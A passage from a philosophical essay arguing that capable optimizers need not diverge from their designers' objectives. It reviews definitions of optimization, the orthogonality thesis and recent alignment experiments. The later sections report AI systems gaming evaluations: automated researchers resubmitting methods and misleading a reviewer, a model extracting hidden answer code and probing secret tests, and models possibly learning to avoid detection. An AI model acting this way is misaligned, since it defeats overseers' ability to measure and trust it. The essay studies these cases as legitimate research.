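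Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point on the slopes, so it belongs to an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, which makes the combined system more robust. The robot also makes the target easier to change, since altering a few memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint considers the possibility of using such changes to make a system's target match our own goals, and his definition does not exclude this.

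His example of a tree raises a more basic problem for the essentialist. A tree grows from a seed towards its full size, and may grow back even if someone cuts it off at the base. Yet nobody has to specify an objective for a wild tree, so there may be no given objective for it to diverge from. If something can optimize without a given objective, diverging from one can't be part of the essence of optimization.

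Flint's definition requires only that the system reliably reach its target. An essentialist could make the conditional claim that part of being a capable optimizer is diverging from a given objective, if there is one. This is the right sort of claim, since the solubility of salt also concerns what would happen under certain conditions, but it does not follow from Flint's definition.

### A definition with success built in

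Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a mathematical definition, which they number 3.1. Let *X* be the set of possible states of the world. A target function *g* assigns each state a value, and a prior *p* gives the probabilities of the states before any optimization, without ruling any of them out. A number *k*, which is zero or greater, represents optimizing power. An optimizer, written Ω, is a map that takes these three inputs and returns a new probability distribution over the states:

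Ω : ℝ≥0 × *M*(*X*, *A*) × Δ(*X*) → Δ(*X*)

Here ℝ≥0 contains the possible levels of power. *M*(*X*, *A*) contains the possible target functions, whose values lie in an interval *A* of real numbers (they must also be measurable, a mild technical condition). Δ(*X*) contains the probability distributions over the states. The map must satisfy four conditions:

- With no optimizing power, the probabilities do not change, so Ω₀(*g*, *p*) = *p*.
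- More power never lowers the expected value of the target, which is the average of *g* weighted by the new probabilities.
- As power increases without limit, probability becomes concentrated on states where the target is high. For any value below the maximum of *g*, the probability of getting a state worth more than that value approaches 1.
- As power increases without limit, the expected value of the target approaches the maximum of *g*.

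(If *g* has no maximum, its least upper bound takes that place, and this may be infinite.)

One map that meets these conditions when there are finitely many states is the Boltzmann optimizer. It multiplies the prior probability of each state *x* by *e* raised to the power *kg*(*x*), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

Ω*ₖ*(*g*, *p*)(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*e*^(*kg*(*x*)) / Σ*ᵧ* *p*(*y*)*e*^(*kg*(*y*))

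The sum in the denominator runs over every state *y*. Suppose there are three equally likely routes, to which the target assigns the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The probabilities then change as follows:

| Optimizing power *k* | Slow route (value 0) | Average route (value 0.5) | Fast route (value 1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 0.66 |
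| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.997 |

The conditions on probability and on expected value are not equivalent when values are unbounded. Suppose an optimizer produces a state worth *k*² with probability 1/*k* and a worthless state otherwise. As *k* grows, its expected value, *k*, increases without limit, but the probability that it produces the worthless state approaches 1. The condition on probability rules out such an optimizer.

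The condition on expected value rules out the reverse case. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and an optimizer puts probability 1/*k* on a state worth −*k* and the rest on the best state. As *k* grows, the probability of the best state approaches 1, but the expected value rises only towards 0. Cross and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent when the target is bounded above and below. If there is a limit to how bad a state can be, a vanishing chance of a bad state cannot keep the expected value from approaching its maximum.

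Human values do not appear in this definition. Cross and colleagues represent them with a separate function, *f*, while the optimizer works on *g*. If *g* is the given objective *G*, the conditions guarantee that the expected value of *G* approaches its maximum as power increases, so the optimizer converges on the given objective by definition. The same is true if *g* is *f*. In one proof, Cross and colleagues rely on the fact that *f* "cannot be catastrophic for itself", which means that optimizing for human values cannot drive those values to their minimum.

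The possible mismatch comes from the scenario in which the paper uses the definition. Researchers train an agent but cannot guarantee that its value function *g* equals the human one, *f*, only that it passes some test of similarity. The paper's theorems concern what can go wrong when *g* passes the test but differs from *f*. The two functions would differ just as much if the agent had no optimizing power.

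Convergence by definition doesn't show that anybody can build a system with the right target, and no physical machine has unlimited power. The definition is also more general than the systems people build. A map Ω accepts every measurable target function *g* as an input, so it resembles a method of optimizing for any objective. Until *g* is chosen, Ω has no given objective to diverge from. A system built to do one thing corresponds to Ω with a particular target and some amount of power, and it diverges if that target is not the one its designers gave it.

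### Writing divergence into the definition

An essentialist could say that all these definitions are incomplete and add a clause about divergence. The term "wayward optimizer" can stand for an optimizer that pursues an objective other than the one its designers gave it. Every wayward optimizer diverges, and diverging is part of what it is to be one.

The word "weed" works in much the same way. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so the definition includes a conflict with somebody's wishes. But it doesn't follow that plants must grow where people don't want them. If a gardener wants dandelions in the lawn, the dandelions there aren't weeds.

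If the definition of "optimizer" included divergence from the given objective, a chess program that pursued exactly the objective its programmers gave it would not be an optimizer, however well it played. So it would not be a counterexample to the claim that all optimizers diverge. But we could not use that claim to predict whether the next chess program will do what its programmers asked, because we would have to know whether it diverges before we could call it an optimizer.

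Stipulations of this kind are harmless when it is clear what they leave out. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not robustly on other data. By definition, then, the two objectives of a pseudo-aligned system would diverge in some situations. This doesn't imply that every learned optimizer is pseudo-aligned, since others may be robustly aligned.

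Even if an optimizer without divergence were impossible, that alone would not make divergence part of the definition of optimization. Fine gives the example of someone who defines a bachelor as an unmarried man and adds that all triangles have three sides. The addition excludes nobody, but it is not part of what it is to be a bachelor.

An essentialist might reply that some definitions are discovered rather than chosen, as when chemists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79. But the atomic number helps explain how gold behaves, whereas it is hard to see how divergence from someone's instructions could explain how an optimizer reaches its target. Searching through options or correcting errors can explain that, whether or not its designers gave it that target.

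### What the bottle cap tests

The word "optimizer" may not refer to anything with a nature of its own. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan considers a definition on which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective does much better than it would if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. By this definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, since the water would spill or evaporate without it. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, objects that the cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed.

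He finds his own liver a more convincing counterexample. Without it he would be dead and unable to earn money, so by the same definition his liver optimizes his bank balance. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he argues that this kind of definition also leaves out real optimizers. He adapts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's stories about people who act on their own decision, although something else would have made them act the same way if they had wavered. Similarly, a route planner might search for the quickest route while a backup was in place to find the same route if it failed. The driver would get home just as soon without the planner, but the planner is still optimizing.

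If optimization is a mathematical property, it may have a definition as exact as that of a prime number. The obvious candidate is the definition by Cross and colleagues, which requires a map that works for every target. The bottle cap fails this test even if we treat tightness as optimizing power and water in the bottle as the target, because no amount of tightening will make a cap push the water out. Strictly speaking, a program that can only play chess fails too. We can still use the mathematics to describe the program, but the definition leaves us to decide what its possible states are, what its target is and what counts as more power.

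Alternatively, optimizers may form a functional kind, which, like thermostats, is defined by what its members do. Flint excludes the bottle cap because water that has escaped has no tendency to go back into the bottle. The supposed target, water inside the bottle, is therefore no smaller than the basin of attraction. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude the bottle cap, but because it does not run an optimization algorithm. Flint includes trees, whereas Hubinger and colleagues say that plants merely follow heuristics that evolution selected.

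The functional definition also has trouble with some computer programs. A reader of Flint's essay described a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation instead of making a series of improving guesses. It seems to be optimizing, but it does not gradually approach its target. Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about their own search-based definition. They worry about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. These definitions agree about the cap for different reasons and disagree about other cases, so "optimizer" may cover several kinds of thing.

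Flint proposes that we ask only whether a whole system is an optimizing system, and stop looking for the optimizer within it. He compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer with asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A person and the economy around them form a system that tends towards a high bank balance, but it need not contain a distinct part that does the optimizing. An essentialist who accepted this would have to restate the claim about divergence for whole systems, which can include the people who set the objective. If a robot's owner keeps correcting it, her wishes help determine where the whole system ends up.

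The remaining possibility is that "optimizer" is a description an observer chooses because it is useful. Yudkowsky calls his test for using it "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". By this test, it is useful to call something an optimizer if we can predict where it will end up better than we can predict the steps it will take. The test excludes the bottle cap, because it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object. But a mind powerful enough to model our brains as machinery might not need to think of us as optimizers either.

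Filan dislikes this result because a program would stop being an optimizer for anyone who had its source code and could calculate what it would do. He wants a definition that people can check against the code before they run it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. A commenter on the post goes further than Yudkowsky and claims that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter argues that bubbles in boiling water look alive until we understand the physics. Someone points out in reply that we can fully understand a program that follows a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain rewards, and still recognise it as an optimization algorithm.

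The reply seems right about that program. But even if optimizers did depend on observers, they would not have to diverge. An observer who follows Yudkowsky's test attributes to a system whichever target best helps to predict it, and that could be the objective its designers gave it.

### Intuitions about hidden natures

Someone may reject all these definitions and still feel that something inside every powerful optimizer makes it diverge. Williamson's doubts about judgements of essence are one reason to distrust that feeling, and the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie gives another. She examines Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's argument that natural kinds, such as water, have essences that science discovers and that determine what our words for those kinds apply to. The argument relies on intuitions about imaginary cases. For example, Kripke and Putnam expect us to judge that a liquid is not water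 if it looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition.

Leslie observes that preschool children have similar intuitions, and she traces them to psychological essentialism, the tendency to believe that members of a category share a hidden inner quality that makes them what they are and causes the features we can see. People can believe in such a quality without knowing what it is. They also apply the belief where it is false, for example when they treat caste as a natural division instead of a social one. If our intuitions about essences come from a bias that appears before we learn any science, they are weak evidence that science has discovered essences.

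The intuitions may also be less uniform than the philosophical argument assumes. When psychologists presented people with such cases, people accepted that the liquid was water in one sense but not truly water in another. Similarly, someone might say that a tree is an optimizer in one sense but not really one in another, without being mistaken about trees.

Leslie's argument is about natural kinds, and its application to AI is a reconstruction. The idea that misalignment lies hidden in the nature of every optimizer, even if nobody can yet say where, resembles the pattern she describes. But like Williamson's argument, hers weakens the evidence for the essentialist claim without refuting it. It also has little force against a definition like that of Cross and colleagues, which states its conditions explicitly and doesn't rely on a hidden quality.

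Some philosophers who doubt real definition accept that we can define a concept but deny that we can define an object in the same sense. Fine asks why concepts should be special. If we can say that the concept of a bachelor is that of an unmarried man, why can't we say what a set is by giving its members, or what a water molecule is by giving its atoms? He argues that defining a word properly already involves saying what its meaning essentially is, so anyone who accepts ordinary definitions accepts at least one sort of essence.

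This does not answer Leslie, since claims about essence can make sense even when our intuitions are bad evidence for them. But it helps the essentialist about optimizers. Even if nature contains no single kind of thing called an optimizer, the concepts that Yudkowsky, Flint and the others define can have natures of their own, which can be sources of necessary truths. However, none of these concepts requires an optimizer's target to differ from the one its designers gave it. The concept of a wayward optimizer does, but an essentialist who relied on it would still have to show that every capable optimizer is wayward.

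## Could there be a capable optimizer that does not diverge?

On Fine's view, if diverging is part of what it is to be a capable optimizer, then every possible capable optimizer diverges. A single possible exception would refute the essentialist claim, even if that optimizer were useless, unaffordable or extremely unlikely.

### An objective that nothing can fail

The simplest candidate is a system whose designers give it a constant objective, such as one that assigns the value 1 to every outcome. The system can't do badly, because every outcome is equally good.

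But it can't optimize for that objective either. If all 1,024 routes are equally good, then 1,024 out of 1,024 rank at least as high as the one the planner picks, and Yudkowsky's measure gives 0 bits. The Boltzmann optimizer gives the same result. When *g* is 1 everywhere, the factor *e*^*k* appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

Ω*ₖ*(*g*, *p*)(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*e*^*k* / Σ*ᵧ* *p*(*y*)*e*^*k* = *p*(*x*)

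The probabilities stay where they were, however large *k* is.

Suppose instead that the system does steer towards something. A planner might come out of training favouring motorways, even though every route had earned it the same reward. It would then score perfectly on the given objective while pursuing a different one, so a perfect score does not guarantee that the objectives match.

An essentialist can fairly reply that trivial objectives don't count. She can exclude them by requiring an objective to rank at least one attainable outcome above another.

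### A program that plays by the winning rule

Noughts and crosses meets that requirement. Suppose a programmer wants a program that wins whenever it can force a win and otherwise avoids losing. She scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Her program follows every continuation to the end of the game and scores the result. It then works backwards, giving each position the highest score among the next positions if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. It plays a move that leads to the highest score. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so an ordinary computer can finish the search easily.

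In this program, the intended, given and pursued objectives are the same. The score ranks results exactly as the programmer does, and the program isn't trained, so training can't have given it a different objective. We can prove from the code what it will do in every position, so we don't have to guess its objective from a sample of its games.

The same method would work for chess, as long as the rules limit the length of a game, but no real computer could complete the search. Searching further would not change what counts as winning. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the view that intelligence and goals are independent, quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

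A better reply to this example is that a capable optimizer must do well across a wide range of situations, which a closed game does not offer. On a board of nine squares, the programmer cares only about the result. A system that could act anywhere would also affect her home, her savings and her neighbours, so her intended objective would have to cover all of them. But this makes a mismatch more likely because people care about so many things, so it gives no reason to expect one when the designer's wishes are simple.

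### The orthogonality thesis

The next candidate is a highly capable optimizer. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an intelligent agent in this sense need not be wise or moral.

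The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence with the goal its designers intended and specified, as well as one devoted to making paperclips. People often cite the thesis as a reason for worry because of the second possibility. But because of the first, anyone who holds that capable optimizers must diverge has to reject the thesis or argue that a system can have such a goal only if its designers did not intend and specify it.

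Bostrom qualifies his thesis. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and a goal may have to be integrated with a system's decision-making before the system can be said to have it. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these qualifications rules out an intelligent system with a sensible goal. He adds in a note that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings would be easy.

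Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis more fully in *General purpose intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took five planets' worth of material to describe. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals.

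Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Designers could pair any measurable goal with such a signal, and AIXI would pursue it better than any other agent could (up to a finite constant). But no computer can run AIXI. So Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources and a goal *G*. This agent tries to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve *G*. If it can succeed, the AI it designs is physically possible.

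Armstrong argues that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis who insists that the designer must fail also has to say that a human society would fail to build an efficient system with goal *G*, even if it had a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to succeed. The opponent must also say that no kind of reinforcement learning or evolution could produce such a system. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong. An opponent of the thesis has to defend them for only some goals, whereas someone who thinks divergence is essential to optimization has to claim that every attempt to give a capable system its goal fails, whatever the goal is.

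AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that inner misalignment is inevitable, because it pursues the objective it is given. But that objective may still differ from what its designers want. A reader of Armstrong's earlier draft objected that AIXI can maximize only a reward it receives through its senses, not the state of the world that its designers care about. Armstrong accepted the correction, and he refers to reward signals in his final version. If the designers want a clean kitchen and AIXI receives its reward from a camera, then AIXI pursues the camera's readings, which may not match the state of the kitchen.

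Some critics deny that intelligence and goals are independent. The forum post *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows are impossible. Another reader of Armstrong's draft suggested that an agent might be unable to improve itself beyond a certain level without philosophical ability, which might lead every such agent to adopt the same goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible.

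Even if these critics are right, they don't help the essentialist. If every sufficiently intelligent agent ended up with one particular goal, designers who gave their system that goal would get exactly what they asked for.

### The same system with different designers

A simpler argument doesn't need the orthogonality thesis. (It is a reconstruction, not one that Bostrom or Armstrong gives.) If designers give a capable optimizer the objective *G* and it pursues *H*, it diverges. If the same system had come from designers who asked for *H*, it would not diverge. For example, a route planner that favours motorways would fail a driver who wanted speed, but it might suit a motorway operator.

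The essentialist might reply that if the designers had asked for *H*, training would have produced a system that pursued some third objective. This may usually be true, but she needs it to be true of every possible method of building a system, including copying. Suppose that *H* is the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, no matter who calculates them. A system that pursues *H* could build a successor by duplicating itself, which Bostrom notes is easy for software. The original would want and specify *H*, and the copy would pursue it. The copy would therefore not diverge from what its own designer wanted, even though the original may have diverged from what its human designers wanted.

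(The goal has to be impersonal. If the original wanted reward for itself, a copy that wanted reward for *itself* would be a rival.)

The copy also would not inevitably drift away from *H* later. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to preserve their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they keep them. He recognises exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win others' trust, but these make drift possible rather than inevitable.

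If the essentialist insists that only human designers count, she is claiming only that capable optimizers diverge from what humans ask of them. The explanation for that divergence might lie in humans rather than in optimization.

### Conceivable, possible and achievable

Conceiving of something doesn't make it possible. We can imagine both that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and that some enormous even number is not, but one of these is impossible. Bostrom says that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An essentialist could grant this and still deny that such a system is possible. She can't deny that the noughts-and-crosses program is possible, because people can actually write it.

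What a counterexample refutes also depends on the kind of necessity being claimed. Philosophers of science like to point out that no solid sphere of gold or enriched uranium is a mile across, but for different reasons. The gold sphere is missing only because nobody has put that much gold together, while a far smaller lump of enriched uranium would set off a nuclear chain reaction. On the usual view, the laws of physics could have been different, so even the absence of the uranium sphere isn't metaphysically necessary.

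The claim that capable optimizers must diverge can likewise be understood in several ways:

| Kind of necessity | Where every capable optimizer would diverge | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | In every possible world, including worlds with other physical laws | Any possible exception, even one with unlimited computing power |
| Physical | In every world with our physical laws | An exception that our laws allow, even if nobody could find or build it |
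| Inevitability under present methods | Wherever people build systems with today's techniques | An exception that those techniques could produce |

Each claim in the table implies the ones below it. An exception built with today's techniques would refute all of them, while one built with unlimited computing power would refute only the metaphysical claim. Any exception in the table would also refute the essentialist claim, because that claim implies the metaphysical one.

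AIXI belongs in the top row, and Armstrong's thought experiment about the designer belongs in the middle one. He is more cautious about systems people could actually build, saying that his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely for them but don't prove it. He therefore also defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts very few constraints on an agent's final goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis at this practical level. It calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic in biology, psychology and practice, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, but it doesn't show that other minds are impossible, so it can't support a claim about every possible optimizer.

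### When a restriction makes the claim empty

The essentialist has now restricted both "objective" and "capable". Such restrictions are legitimate if we can tell whether a system meets them before we know whether it diverges. We can check whether an objective ranks some outcomes above others, and we can test a system on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The restricted claim could then turn out to be false, so it isn't true merely by definition.

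Other restrictions make it true by stipulation that capable optimizers diverge, as the definition of a wayward optimizer does. If an objective counts as serious only when no system could adopt it exactly, then every system diverges from every serious objective. Likewise, if a system counts as truly capable only once it has formed goals that its designers did not choose, then every truly capable system diverges.

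Someone might also make the narrower but still substantial claim that capable optimizers diverge whenever people give them the whole of human morality as an objective. This could be true and very important, but it is no longer a claim about *any* given objective.

The copying example satisfies the legitimate restrictions. Its objective isn't trivial, and the system can be as widely capable as the essentialist likes. Her best remaining reply is that no such system is possible, but she would need an argument for this.

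### Changing divergence without changing capability

Experiments can show whether divergence and capability rise and fall together in the systems people build, though they can't survey all possible worlds. If capability alone determined how much a system diverged, nobody could reduce the divergence without also making the system less capable.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested an odd remedy for reward hacking, which is earning a reward in a way that its designers did not intend. They trained two versions of a small language model on programming problems for which every example solution cheated by returning a fixed value that passed the one visible test but did not solve the problem in general. For one version, the training prompts only described the problem. For the other, the prompts also included a request for code that would pass the visible test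 and fail on other inputs. The researchers then gave both models ordinary problems, without asking them to cheat, and checked the answers against two more tests that the models could not see.

The model that was told to cheat during training cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from changing the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model trained on an explicit request to cheat does not learn to cheat when nobody asks.

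The divergence here is between the intended objective, correct code, and the one pursued. Both conditions used the same example solutions, so the difference came from the accompanying instructions.

Wichers and colleagues found similar effects in three other settings, where the unwanted behaviours were agreeing with a user's wrong answers, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing abusive replies. The models largely kept the skills that the training was meant to teach. But the method was sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the tendency to agree with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used this remedy in training production models. It substantially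 reduced emergent misalignment in those models, which is misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of bad training example to unrelated situations.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a broader test. Automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented and tested ways to retrain small language models. Each project targeted one of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on a single processor and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

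For each safety test *b*, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the retraining had closed. Since a perfect score is 1,

closed(*b*) = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closes a quarter of the gap to 1. The researchers combined the results for several tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also rejected a method if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

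For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a safety test that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

In these experiments, people greatly changed how much a model diverged while its measured capability stayed about the same. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't test, and that they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The results also do not refute the essentialist claim, which is only that there must be some divergence, however small.

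### Divergence that persists

The automated researchers themselves sometimes diverged, pursuing a higher score instead of the better method it was meant to indicate. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a better score. In others, the researchers built training data that imitated the test or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals.

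METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported more serious cheating in June. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

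The cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

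This is evidence that today's methods do not eliminate divergence as models improve, but it doesn't show that improvement causes divergence. METR published no cheating rate and believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A model that cheats under one set of instructions but not another has the same abilities in both cases.

Not every error is a sign that a system has the wrong objective, however. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is inconsistent. They used a standard decomposition:

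error = bias² + variance

Suppose two heating systems have a target of 20 degrees. One always produces 22 degrees, and the other produces 18 half the time and 22 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The steady system's error is all bias, as we would expect if its target were 22 degrees. The erratic system's error is all variance, because its average temperature is exactly right. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the steady system and 1 for the erratic one.

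Language models answered the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and their answers were compared. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be less systematic on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

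In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. We would expect the opposite if more capable systems were bound to pursue the wrong objective.

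But the experiments used tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues split bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective (inner misalignment) and a part that comes from training on the wrong objective (outer misalignment). They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in highly capable systems with badly specified objectives. Their findings are therefore evidence against the idea that capability brings inner misalignment with it, but they are little evidence about outer misalignment.

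### Why less divergence is not zero divergence

The remedies still leave a good deal of misbehaviour. In two of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of automated researchers closed only 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap. In a separate trial, another Claude model retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released model scored 72 per cent, which is not close to perfect either.

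*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026) reports the same pattern for a version of the inoculation remedy that begins at an earlier stage of training. The researchers then trained the models on examples of risky advice. On questions similar to those examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.21 with the remedy and 0.49 without it. On less similar questions, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The remedy more than halved both rates but left them well above zero.

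A measured misbehaviour rate of zero would not prove that a model never misbehaves either. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of its answers has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of producing 100 independent answers with no misbehaviour. More answers would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the kinds of question on the test.

Dubiński and colleagues show that how misaligned a model appears can depend heavily on the questions used to test it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. Even when flawed code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to format its answers like code, the figure rose to 25 per cent.

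The inoculation remedy can hide misbehaviour in the same way. In another experiment, models trained without the remedy identified themselves as Hitler in 31 per cent of their answers when asked their name in a certain format. Most of the models trained with the remedy almost never did so, but when the researchers repeated the instruction they had used in training, nearly every answer was "Hitler".

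*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that automated research could also mislead the people who rely on it, by producing convincing results with serious errors that nobody has noticed. Similarly, METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

All this makes it very hard to prove by experiment that a large language model does not diverge. But the essentialist can't take the remaining misbehaviour as proof that such a model must diverge, because some of it may be inconsistency and the rest may come from the training data or the instructions.

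Even if every capable model ever tested diverged, capability might not be the cause. People would also have built these models with similar methods, trained them on finite data and judged them by imperfect measures. Any of these factors could be responsible, and testing more models of the same kind would not tell us which.

Even if capable optimizers diverged with a frequency of exactly 100 per cent, exceptions would be possible. Hägele and colleagues remark that, among all the systems that change over time according to some rule, those that optimize for a fixed objective form a set of measure zero, which roughly means that the probability of picking one at random is zero. But a set of measure zero can still have members. For example, a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half, even though one half is in that range.

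## When a proxy fails under optimization, what makes it fail?

The best mathematical support for the claim that optimizers must be misaligned comes from theorems about proxies. Each theorem assumes that a system optimizes for something other than what people want, and proves that under certain conditions this leaves them worse off. The theorems differ in how many proxies they cover. Even if a theorem proves that some proxy leads to disaster, nearly all proxies could be harmless. A proof that every proxy leads to disaster would be much more worrying, since designers can rarely state exactly what they want.

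### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who values several attributes of the world but can specify only some of them. A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute. The designer's utility *U* rises with each attribute. So does a cost function *C*, which must not exceed zero because resources are limited. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system receives a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and it raises the proxy as far as these limits allow.

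Their first theorem covers every proxy of this kind. If the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the system had not reached a final state.

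One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 4 and cannot fall below 0, so that utility is 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The system might first use the spare resources to raise both to about 5.8, which brings utility to 19.7. After that, it can raise them only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start, while an even split of 5 each would have given 20.

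The second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. Under a condition called compactness, optimizing for any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness means roughly that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, the result eventually becomes either infeasible or bad. (Formally, for every number *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a closed and bounded set.) The theorem holds whichever algorithm the system uses. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

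In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his example, utility is the sum of two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* cannot exceed 20. Compactness holds here. A system that maximizes only *x* ends up with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, for a utility of about 4.25. If both features started at 3, utility has fallen from 6. If both started at 2, utility has risen from 4, because *y* could fall by only 2 while *x* rose by about 2.25. Compactness therefore doesn't tell us whether optimizing for a proxy will do harm in a particular world.

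The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can be. Neth shows that we can compress the utilities in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, yet a system that maximizes only *x* still ends up in the same inferior corner.

He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal balance: in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
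- Actual balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

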